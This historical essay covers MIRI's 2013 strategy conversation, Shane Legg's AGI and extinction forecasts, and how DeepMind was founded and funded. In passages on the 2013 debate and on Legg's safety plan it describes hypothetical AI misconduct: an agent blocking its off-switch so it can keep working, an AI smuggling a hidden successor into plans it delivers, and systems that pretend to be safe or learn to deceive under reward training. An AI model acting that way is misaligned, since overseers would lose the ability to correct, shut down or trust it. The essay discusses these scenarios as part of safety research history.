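The institute, by then called MIRI, discussed much of this again on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, met three people who doubted its strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, also at Stanford, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of twelve disagreements, which all five had approved, along with a 62-page transcript. MIRI had edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the wording may not be exactly what people said.

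Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to some AGI project thirty years later. The people running it would need to have worked "from the ground up" with much more concern for safety than he saw anywhere. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of "arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one. He said it might be possible, but that it seemed "too optimistic" to count on.

Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain things about its behaviour. But he expected the easiest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Steinhardt thought the choice was more a matter of degree. He argued that the more technical safety work people did, the later in the process they could add the results. Building safety in from the beginning would take the least technical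 work, but it would mean persuading many more people to do it.

Amodei asked at what level safety had to begin. He wondered whether a system that could see as well as a person would already be unsafe if Google built it using statistical learning that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to put such a component into a Friendly AI, provided the learning algorithm itself was well understood. He worried about the parts that chose actions, especially those that let the AI rewrite itself. His answer narrows "from the ground up" to the overall architecture and the parts that control the machine's goals.

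They disagreed more sharply about an AI that makes people smile. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out weak and can produce smiles only by making people happy. It does this ten thousand times, and its programmers are satisfied. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly and covers the universe with them. Steinhardt called it "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei thought it strange that a machine with such a detailed understanding of people would have such a crude goal.

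Yudkowsky replied that the machine would know the difference between a smile and happiness. The programmers would be the ones mistaken, because they had seen its behaviour but not its goal. He argued that an AI with false beliefs can learn from its bad predictions, because "reality bites back", but that an AI with the wrong goal gets no such correction. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would have faulty pictures of the world and fail before they could do much harm, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could not be safe unless it worked, but he saw no reason why competence would guarantee safety.

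Karnofsky, like Legg, thought that much of the work should wait. In a 2011 conversation with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), he said that new tools for thinking about intelligence might well make the institute's work moot before AGI arrived. In 2013 he said that the right laboratory for these problems was one "where you're able to poke your AI". He put the chance of solving the problem without better tools at basically zero. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast for this approach, and that an AI helpful enough to solve the problem might not be safe.

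Yudkowsky answered the complaint that early theory is too shaky to be useful by stating a specific problem. He asked for a design for a goal-seeking agent that would let people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that always stops when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky objected that an agent trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would still have a reason to put its hand in front of the button, since it couldn't build much after being switched off. Steinhardt agreed that this harder version mattered, but thought researchers had to solve other problems first. The exchange had at least made the question clearer without either of them building anything.

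The conversation came closest to agreement on transparency, meaning how well people can see what an AI is doing internally and why. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a protein factory that would help to cure malaria. The plans would contain the hidden seed of another AI, labelled as something that makes the cure more efficient, with an explanation too hard to follow. Amodei replied that good tools for reading the first AI's internal state ought to reveal the seed, because that AI would predict very different futures with and without it. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky was not hopeful. He said that AI researchers first look for algorithms that work, only then try to understand them, and use them anyway if that proves hard.

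His own approach involved much AGI research. He expected about 10 percent of the work on Friendly AI to go into specifying its goals, and the other 90 percent into building the rest of the machine rigorously enough that it would keep those goals. Muehlhauser worried that somebody would use the results to build an ordinary AGI, so he was unsure how much of the work MIRI could do in public.

### What happened next

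AI companies took the machine-learning route that Muehlhauser had thought easiest. Yudkowsky suggested during the conversation that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Today's leading systems are neural networks, which developers typically train on an enormous amount of text and then train further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This order is much closer to Legg's than to the institute's.

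Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about how many people would take an interest. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how an AI could learn for itself what goals people wanted it to have, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. By 2017 Legg, Amodei and others had published a joint paper on training AI from human judgements of its behaviour.

Today's systems can tell happiness from a smile, as Amodei and Steinhardt expected, but Yudkowsky had never doubted that a capable AI would be able to. Their generally good behaviour doesn't refute the institute either, because it had warned in 2010 that unsafe machines might behave well until they became powerful. This makes its argument hard to test, since both sides would predict good behaviour. Researchers could learn more by finding out whether they can read a system's goals reliably enough to catch one that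 is only pretending to be safe. Yudkowsky also thought the pace of events mattered, and said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters, because people would then have some warning.

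## Legg's estimates of when AGI will come and whether it will kill us

Shane Legg has given 2028, or a year close to it, as his estimate for AGI since before he co-founded DeepMind. He has been far less definite about the danger. His best-known figure for the risk of human extinction is "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", from June 2011, and he introduced it by saying that he didn't know. His main estimates answer several different questions:

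| Date | Question | Legg's answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | What might happen by the early 2020s? | The "Halloween Scenario": fast progress towards AGI and no practical theory of Friendly AI |
| December 2009 | When will roughly human-level AGI arrive? | Most likely 2025, on average 2028, with 90% confidence in 2018 to 2036 |
| June 2011 | By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, if politics and the economy develop well and no global catastrophe halts progress? | 2018, 2028 and 2050 |
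| June 2011 | How likely is human extinction as a result of badly done AI? | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", for extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| June 2011 | Do the risks from AI outweigh other existential risks? | AI is the "number 1 risk for this century" |
| December 2011 | When will human-level AGI arrive, barring something like a nuclear war? | Most likely 2025, on average 2028 |
| December 2011 | What will exist within eight years? | An impressive "proto-AGI" |
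| May 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | Yes |
| 2023 | Will researchers know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend? | 70% |
| October 2023 | Will AGI exist by 2028? | 50% |
| December 2025 | Will "minimal AGI" exist by 2028? | 50% |
| December 2025 | When will "full AGI" exist? | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

### The Halloween scenario

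On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of his 43 slides set out the Halloween scenario. According to Wood, it began with three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that could do a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
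- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get results promising enough to win them time on the biggest supercomputers, which by then would be a thousand times faster than desktops. The problem was that nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

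Wood explained that the jump in speed mattered because a program that was almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with completely unpredictable results. The Singularity Institute made a similar argument about spare hardware in its 2010 paper.

Legg's evidence that AGI might be so close was fairly thin. He pointed to MC-AIXI, the program that approximates AIXI. It could already learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in good strategies, and its developers were moving on to draughts. He had also asked neuroscientists whether they would understand the brain's reward system before 2020, and they typically said they would, well before then.

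### Where 2028 came from

Two months later, Legg put numbers on his expectations in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he estimated the probability of each year more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely, but the chance of a date in the 2030s raised the mean to 2028. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

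Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020 and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. Researchers still had to find the right algorithms, and he thought the brain offered good hints. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to serve as the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in an AGI.

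In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg gave a somewhat different account of his reasoning. He said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He had expected computing power and the world's data to grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that could use them more valuable and attract more investment in finding them. He expected that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would follow.

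This is close to what happened, but in the 2009 post Legg wrote at length about computing power and the brain and did not mention the growth of data. He may have considered data and left it out, or what later worked may have influenced how he remembered his reasons.

Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors on the 2010 paper, objected in the comments that Legg was too confident. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge disagreed, Legg needed a good explanation before putting 90 percent on an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, but he didn't think Tenenbaum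 was, because he considered cognitive science too speculative to be much help.

Shulman had a point about the disagreement. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, from a 2009 AGI conference, the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI passing a Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The respondents presumably took the subject seriously, but Legg's middle date was still twelve years earlier than theirs. His question was not quite the same, though.

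The blogger Al Fin, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), objected to the forecast for a different reason. Al Fin thought human intelligence was not algorithmic, so researchers looking for the right algorithm had no working model to copy and would probably take longer than they expected. This argument now looks weak, because the researchers who made the most progress used algorithms and didn't copy the brain in any detail.

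### Two forecasts in 2011

The June 2011 figures come from the written interview in which Legg gave his "chicken and egg" answer about safety. Alexander Kruel was asking many experts much the same questions for LessWrong, and Gyrodiot (2020) later collected the series in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. On 31 December that year, Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal curve rises fairly quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, so it suits an event that could be long delayed.

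Both forecasts include 2028, but they don't match. Legg's June dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, though this is a rough check and not a calculation he published.

1. The 50 percent date gives a median of 17 years.
2. The other two dates give the spread, σ (sigma). In a log-normal distribution, the 10 and 90 percent points each lie 1.28σ from the median on a logarithmic scale. Here ln(17/7) is 0.89 and ln(39/17) is 0.83, so σ is about 0.67.
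3. The mode is 17 × e^(−σ²), or about 11 years, which is 2022.
4. The mean is 17 × e^(σ²/2), or about 21 years, which is 2032.

Legg's most likely year for AGI was three years earlier in his June answers than in his December post, while his average was four years later. The December figures imply a median of about 2027 and a 90 percent chance of AGI by about 2036. In June, Legg had given 2050 for that 90 percent chance.

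He may have answered Kruel quickly, without going back to his own curve. It is unclear how surprised Legg would have been in 2011 to learn that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2040. He should have been only mildly surprised according to his June figures, but very surprised according to his December ones.

### The extinction figure

Kruel asked how likely badly done AI was to have "negative" consequences, by which he meant human extinction. Legg said it depended on the definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but this could mean within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

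Kruel asked about the risk of extinction from badly done AI. The overall risk also depends on how likely AI is to be badly done, which Kruel did not ask and Legg did not say. If that chance were one in two, for instance, a 50 percent risk from badly done AI would add only 25 percentage points to the overall risk. Legg's answer doesn't make clear whether he meant badly done AI or human-level AI in general, so it isn't safe to quote it as his overall probability of doom.

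Legg also did not mean that the true figure lay between 5 and 50 percent. He had worked out a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, with 90 percent of it between 2018 and 2036, but "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" was not based on one. Averaging the two numbers to get 27.5 percent would therefore attribute to him a forecast he had declined to make.

Legg was more willing to rank the risks. He put AI first for this century and an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently". He wanted much more money spent on the risks from AI but thought the main obstacle was cultural, since few people took seriously the idea of human-level AGI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that an arms race might start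 once they did.

Legg's views on whether AGI will kill us don't follow from his estimates of when it will come, since someone could expect AGI in 2028 and think it harmless. He connected the two in the Halloween scenario, where an early date was bad because the theory of Friendly AI would not be ready.

### Legg's later statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg signed it. The statement did not specify how large the risk was, so a person could sincerely sign it whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

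The same year, Legg told TIME that he and others had a 70 percent chance of solving the problem of controlling powerful AI by 2028. He thought that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't taken this into account. The remaining 30 percent includes cases in which AGI hasn't arrived by 2028 either and cases in which researchers solve the problem a year late, so it isn't his estimate of the chance of disaster.

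His optimism rests on a plan he outlined to Patel. An AI facing a difficult choice should work through its options step by step, predict what each would lead to, and judge the results against ethical principles that people have given it. People would check its reasoning. Patel objected that a machine could understand ethics and still not care about it, and that rewarding it for seeming ethical might train it to deceive. Legg agreed that training by reward had some dangers, and thought it more robust to examine the reasoning directly.

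Yudkowsky and Amodei had much the same argument in 2013 about whether people could see what an AI was really aiming at. Legg's plan works only if the reasoning people read is the reasoning that produces the AI's behaviour. He acknowledged this in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry.

In that interview he guessed that minimal AGI, at the level of a typical person, was about two years away, though it could be one year or five. Full AGI would take another three to six years, according to The Decoder. Aigazine reported that he repeated the 50 percent figure for 2028 while hiring a senior economist to study what the economy might look like after AGI.

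Legg told TIME that he had never changed his mind about 2028. His forecast has nevertheless become much bolder, because 2028 was 17 years away in 2011 and only about three years away by December 2025. On the log-normal curve fitted to his June 2011 answers, if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 would be less than one in five. Legg put it at 50 percent, so something he saw in the intervening years must have raised his confidence, presumably the progress of large language models.

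He has also become clearer about what he is predicting. In June 2011 he complained that "human level" was a rather vague term. He now proposes a test in two stages. First, the AI has to match typical human performance on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands. Then a team of people gets a month or two to examine the system and look for an ordinary mental task that it can't do. If they find nothing, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

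### How the forecasts have fared

Legg predicted computing power well. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier became the first to pass 10¹⁸ calculations a second on the standard speed test, two years later than he had predicted. Desktops were slower than the Halloween scenario assumed. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 reached less than a tenth of a petaflop in single-precision arithmetic, the measure Legg had used for desktops in 2009, though it was faster at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

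The rest of the scenario was broadly right but wrong in some details. Neural networks with many layers took over the field, and the groups with promising results got enormous computers. Legg was also right that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. But deep belief networks went out of fashion, and the main advances did not depend on a full understanding of the brain's reward system. The sudden leap to superintelligence did not happen either. Developers instead trained a series of larger models over several years, each better than the last.

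His prediction of a proto-AGI is easier to check. In December 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. It would have learned nearly all of these abilities, and it could also solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019 researchers had built separate systems with most of these abilities, but no well-known single system combined them.

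The usual candidate for the system Legg predicted is Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind released in 2022. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it was more than two years late and did not process sound. It had also learned mainly by imitating examples of tasks done well, some of them from other AI programs, and imitation is weaker than the ability to solve new problems. Legg's prediction was a near miss. He might have been right if somebody had made a serious effort to combine the pieces in 2019, but he had predicted a working system.

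Legg's forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 has two years left. A single outcome can't prove it right or wrong, and Legg told Patel he would not be surprised if AGI took longer. The year he had thought most likely, 2025, passed without AGI by his own definition. In December 2025 he said that AI systems still could not easily learn new skills over time the way a person does in a new job, and that they had trouble with some kinds of visual reasoning. For instance, they might misjudge which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away.

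Progress since then has been very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Seven more doublings at that rate would bring it to more than 3,000 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, by about the end of 2028.

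This makes 2028 look like a reasonable guess, but METR's tasks are largely in software, and success half the time is a much lower standard than Legg's. An AI that programmed brilliantly but could not do something ordinary would fail his test. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes METR's graph, a breakthrough in mathematics, and AI's continuing struggle to run a business in its evidence.

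AI has also begun to do some of what Legg reserves for full AGI before it has reached minimal AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped produce several major results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This unevenness is consistent with Legg's 2025 prediction that AI would reach professional level and beyond in fields like mathematics while it still had gaps elsewhere. But it makes it harder to identify when AI reaches "human level".

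Google DeepMind says AGI is close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but outsiders' forecasts have also moved towards Legg's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was once 50 years away. By February 2026, forecasters there gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033.

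Many recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that professional-standard forecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected less progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their mid-January prediction for METR's measure already looked too low by early March.

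Legg deserves a lot of credit for holding to a date that most of his field thought absurd. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both considered him "pretty crazy" until they changed their own forecasts in 2023. But he wasn't the only person to name a year in the 2020s. Tim Tyler, a commenter on the 2009 post, had published almost the same estimate a year earlier, and Al Fin complained about how many such predictions there were. With so many people guessing, some were bound to come close, so the date's accuracy is only modest evidence that Legg's reasoning was sound.

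Legg's record on timing is even weaker evidence about the danger. His remark about extinction concerned the year after human-level AI arrives, and that year hasn't begun. His 2028 date has held up well, but he has no comparable record to support his estimate of a 70 percent chance of solving the safety problem in time.

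## How the founders met each other and Peter Thiel

In December 2009, when Shane Legg published his estimate of 2028 for AGI, he was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London. He met Demis Hassabis there that year. By the end of September 2010, they had brought in Mustafa Suleyman, pitched their plans to Peter Thiel in San Francisco and registered a company. Documents from the time show where Hassabis and Legg worked and what they said in public. Accounts of what happened in private, including the introduction to Thiel, come almost entirely from memories that people shared between 2017 and 2026.

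### Colleagues at the Gatsby unit

Public notices place both Legg and Hassabis at the unit in 2010. The announcement of Legg's Oxford seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), calls him a postdoctoral research associate there in March. In August, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) described Hassabis, who had finished his doctorate the year before, as a research fellow there.

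Only later accounts describe the meeting itself. tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, dates it to 2009, during Legg's fellowship. The summary isn't very reliable. For instance, it claims that Legg's thesis ends with a warning that intelligent machines would resist being switched off, but the last section of the thesis doesn't argue this. But the date it gives for the meeting fits the records.

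The biography, *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), is a better source. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and also on Suleyman, who has since fallen out with him. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby called a lecture by Legg "the 2009 speech that caused the foundation of DeepMind".

A grainy video of the lecture survives. As Mallaby describes it, Legg said that algorithms were improving, data was piling up online and computers were getting faster, so superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Towards the end he turned to the danger, with an excited smile. An audience member objected that he had described a threat to humanity without offering a remedy. Legg answered, "How do we stop it?", and more or less giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is too absurd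 to take in.

The talk in Mallaby's story was probably Legg's Halloween talk at Birkbeck College. Wood mentioned two days later that videos of it were on YouTube, and in his report, too, the danger came at the end. The dates don't quite match, because Legg's last slide was about the early 2020s, but Mallaby may have had Legg's general forecast in mind. Mallaby did not tell Ferriss whether Hassabis was in the room.

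Meeting as colleagues and bonding over a lecture may well both have happened. But the lecture cannot have given Hassabis the idea of building AGI, because he told The Kurzweil Library in August 2010 that he had decided to pursue it in 2005. In the same interview, he said he had taken a doctorate in neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He later said he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. If he meant that literally, he began in about August 2009, more than two months before Halloween.

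The lecture might still explain why Hassabis chose Legg, since few researchers would discuss AGI openly and his colleague was doing so on camera. Legg may not have been his first choice, though. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a blog post about Mallaby's biography, Hassabis turned to Legg because his old friend David Silver still felt burned by their previous venture. Silver had helped found Elixir, the games studio that Hassabis ran until it closed in 2005, and had quit exhausted after its most ambitious game proved a disappointment. Silver later joined DeepMind.

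Hassabis and Legg had similar ideas about how to pursue AGI. In his Oxford seminar, Legg argued that neuroscience had begun to reveal the overall design of the brain, and that this offered useful hints for AGI. Hassabis made much the same argument in San Francisco five months later. They may have reached this view independently, since Legg had already devoted several pages of his 2008 thesis to the neocortex.

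### How Suleyman joined

Suleyman came to DeepMind through a family friendship. According to tianpan.co, his best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis pitched the company to him over a game of poker. Both men were serious poker players. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said Hassabis became a competitive player around his time at Cambridge.

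There is no known contemporary record of this conversation, and later accounts may exaggerate the importance of the poker game. The friendship is easier to believe, because it explains how a neuroscientist came to start an AI company with someone who had no technical training. Besides his work on the helpline and for the mayor of London, Suleyman had co-founded Reos Partners, a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. He knew how institutions worked and how to negotiate with them, while the other two had spent most of their careers on software and research.

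It is unclear exactly when he joined. In the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe all three men as looking for money in 2010, which suggests that he had joined by the time Hassabis and Legg flew to California.

### Two talks in San Francisco

The 2010 Singularity Summit took place on 14 and 15 August at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco. An announcement posted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised more than twenty speakers, a ballroom with 1,100 seats and tickets at up to $685. It named Ray Kurzweil, the magician James Randi and Irene Pepperberg, who studies intelligence in animals, among the main attractions, while Hassabis and Legg were further down the programme.

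On the Saturday, Hassabis gave a talk titled "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". He had explained the approach to The Kurzweil Library over Skype a couple of days before. He wanted to find out which algorithms the brain uses and write programs that did the same job, rather than copy its cells or chemistry. The brain works under constraints that don't apply to silicon, so he thought the programs might work quite differently from the brain.

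He said, for example, that existing software could learn to recognise things in an image, but researchers had no good way to get from there to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. Researchers at University College London, he said, were investigating how the brain does this, using methods ranging from brain scans to recordings of single cells.

This set him apart from the people who hoped to reach AGI by simulating a brain in detail. IBM and the Swiss Blue Brain project were both attempting such simulations. Hassabis thought that method was at least 50 years from producing AGI. He took as his model an object-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that borrowed its general design from the visual system.

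JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature about the company, opens with Hassabis walking to the podium like someone trying to control his nerves. He began, "So today I'm going to be talking about different approaches to building…", stopped, and then said "AGI". The article suggests he had just realised that he was stating his ambition out loud. That seems doubtful, and he may just have been nervous. He had stated the same ambition to a reporter that week, and few audiences were less likely to object to the word.

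Legg spoke about how to tell whether such a machine was intelligent. He presented an early version of the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test he and Joel Veness published the following year. Bayesian Investor (2010), a blog whose author attended, called Legg's talk the most interesting of the Summit. Legg said he could automatically run AI programs through more than a thousand environments. He did not specify the full set of possible environments, because that would take a 50-page paper, and he admitted that much of the work had been done in the previous week.

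Neither talk was a pitch for a company. The Kurzweil Library's preview describes the project as university research and does not mention a start-up, although Hassabis had, by his own account, been preparing for months to ask Thiel for money.

### The introduction to Thiel

Thiel entertained Summit guests at home in 2010, as he had in 2007. Hassabis went to the party at Thiel's San Francisco town house, after what he told Metz and colleagues was a year of preparing for the meeting. They report that he felt lucky to find a chessboard in the living room. He had once been the world's second-best under-14 player, and he knew that Thiel loved chess.

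Metz and colleagues do not give the date of the party, but they describe Hassabis as 34. He turned 34 on 27 July 2010, and they say the founders were working on their AI by that autumn, so the party must have happened around the time of the Summit.

The article also states that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Cade Metz, its lead reporter, had already written this in his 2021 book *Genius Makers*, so the article and the book count as one account.

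Mallaby has given two accounts of how Hassabis met Thiel. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and got his attention with a remark about chess, and that Thiel invited him to his house for the next day. Mallaby did not mention Yudkowsky there. But in Millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

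Other accounts differ. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) retells the Times story but leaves out Yudkowsky, and tianpan.co describes Thiel as hosting the entire Summit at his mansion.

| Account | Where Hassabis met Thiel | Who introduced them | Who made the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Party at Thiel's town house | Yudkowsky | Hassabis's "group" |
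| Business Insider | Party at Thiel's home | Not mentioned | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman |
| Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations | The Summit | Not mentioned | Hassabis |
| Millicosm, on Mallaby's book | The Summit | Yudkowsky, whom Hassabis had met through Legg | Not described |
| tianpan.co | The Summit, wrongly placed at Thiel's mansion | Not mentioned | Hassabis |

The sources probably don't really disagree about where the two men met. The party was for people at the Summit, so someone telling the story quickly could easily say they met "at the Summit". tianpan.co seems to have merged the party and the conference into one event. The Times version is the best guess because it is more detailed and fits what Thiel had done before.

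Yudkowsky probably played a part in the introduction. Mallaby left him out of a short spoken answer but didn't deny that he was involved. Yudkowsky was an obvious person to introduce them, since he knew Thiel as a donor to his institute and Legg at least as a commenter on his blog.

On the other hand, Metz and Mallaby both interviewed Hassabis, so their accounts may agree because both rely on his memory. Metz and colleagues give no source for the introduction and quote neither Yudkowsky nor Thiel about it. The introduction also makes a good story, since Yudkowsky became the best-known opponent of building AGI, and people tend to repeat good stories whether or not anyone has checked them. An email from August 2010 would be better evidence than all of these accounts.

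The accounts also differ on whether Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis alone or Hassabis and Legg together. If Millicosm reports Mallaby's version correctly, the introductions began with Legg, because he knew Yudkowsky and Hassabis did not. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders "had a connection" to Yudkowsky. Legg's connection is well documented, but they don't explain Suleyman's.

Whoever introduced him to Yudkowsky, Hassabis must have had some contact with the institute before the party, because he was already on the Summit's programme. An introduction at a party can mean very little, and none of these accounts mentions Yudkowsky recommending the company as an investment or even knowing that Hassabis planned to ask for one.

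### The bishop, the knight and the pitch

Hassabis expected to have "literally one minute" with Thiel, according to tianpan.co, in a room full of people pitching technology ideas, and he decided not to talk about his company. He had read everything he could find about Thiel and learned that Thiel had played chess as a junior. So he asked Thiel why chess was such a remarkable game and gave his own answer, the tension between the bishop and the knight.

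Chess players usually value bishops and knights about equally, at roughly three pawns each. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but is confined to squares of one colour, while a knight moves a short distance at a time but can eventually reach every square. Which is better depends on the position, so exchanging one for the other changes the character of the game. Hassabis thought this imbalance kept chess from becoming stale. Thiel apparently hadn't thought of it that way before, and he invited Hassabis to come back the next day.

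Nearly every account includes the chess remark, with small differences in wording. The accounts probably all go back to Hassabis, and the story reflects well on him. His claim to have prepared for a year is harder to assess, but it suggests that he went to the Summit largely to meet Thiel.

The real pitch took place at Thiel's house, between 14 and 16 August if the party was on the eve of the conference or on one of its two evenings. It is less clear who was there. Business Insider names all three founders, but it was summarising the Times article, in which Metz and colleagues write only that "his group made their pitch". Mallaby's short account mentions only Hassabis. Legg was in San Francisco for his own talk and very likely went along. Suleyman wasn't speaking at the Summit, so his presence is less certain.

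In the earliest of these recollections, a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", presumably meaning the pitch and not the minute about chess. But Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought that a big technology company could only succeed in Silicon Valley. Hassabis said that they "eventually" persuaded him that there were good reasons to stay in London, so at least some of the discussion must have come later. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested about £1.4 million.

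### When DeepMind was founded

According to Companies House, the British register of companies, the founders registered DeepMind on 23 September 2010, less than six weeks after the Summit. When Hassabis made his pitch, the company did not yet legally exist, and he and Legg still had university posts.

According to Metz and colleagues, the name DeepMind referred to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), neuroscience, and Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

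In the abstract of *From academia to industry*, a talk on the company's history, Legg writes that he left academia in 2010 to co-found DeepMind, and the register also gives 2010. Some sources give 2011 as the founding year. The notice for *General Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 lecture by Hassabis at University College London, begins "Founded in 2011 in London", and it deserves some attention because Hassabis was the company's chief executive. Whoever wrote the notice may have been counting from the company's first full year of work, or made a mistake.

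## Who paid for DeepMind, and why

DeepMind had nothing to sell when its founders registered it in September 2010, and AGI was likely to take them many years, so the company depended on investors until Google bought it in January 2014. The largest investor was Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures and some smaller backers also bought shares.

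Most people who invest in a start-up expect a profit. Some of DeepMind's investors also believed in AGI and wanted somebody to build it. Others thought AGI might be disastrous and wanted to see what the company was doing. These motives are hard to tell apart because each leads people to buy the same shares. The investors' later actions, when DeepMind became expensive and then came up for sale, are often better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave.

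DeepMind's annual return at Companies House is the best record of who owned it when it was sold. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the main holdings. The values in this table assume a price of $650 million.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at the sale |
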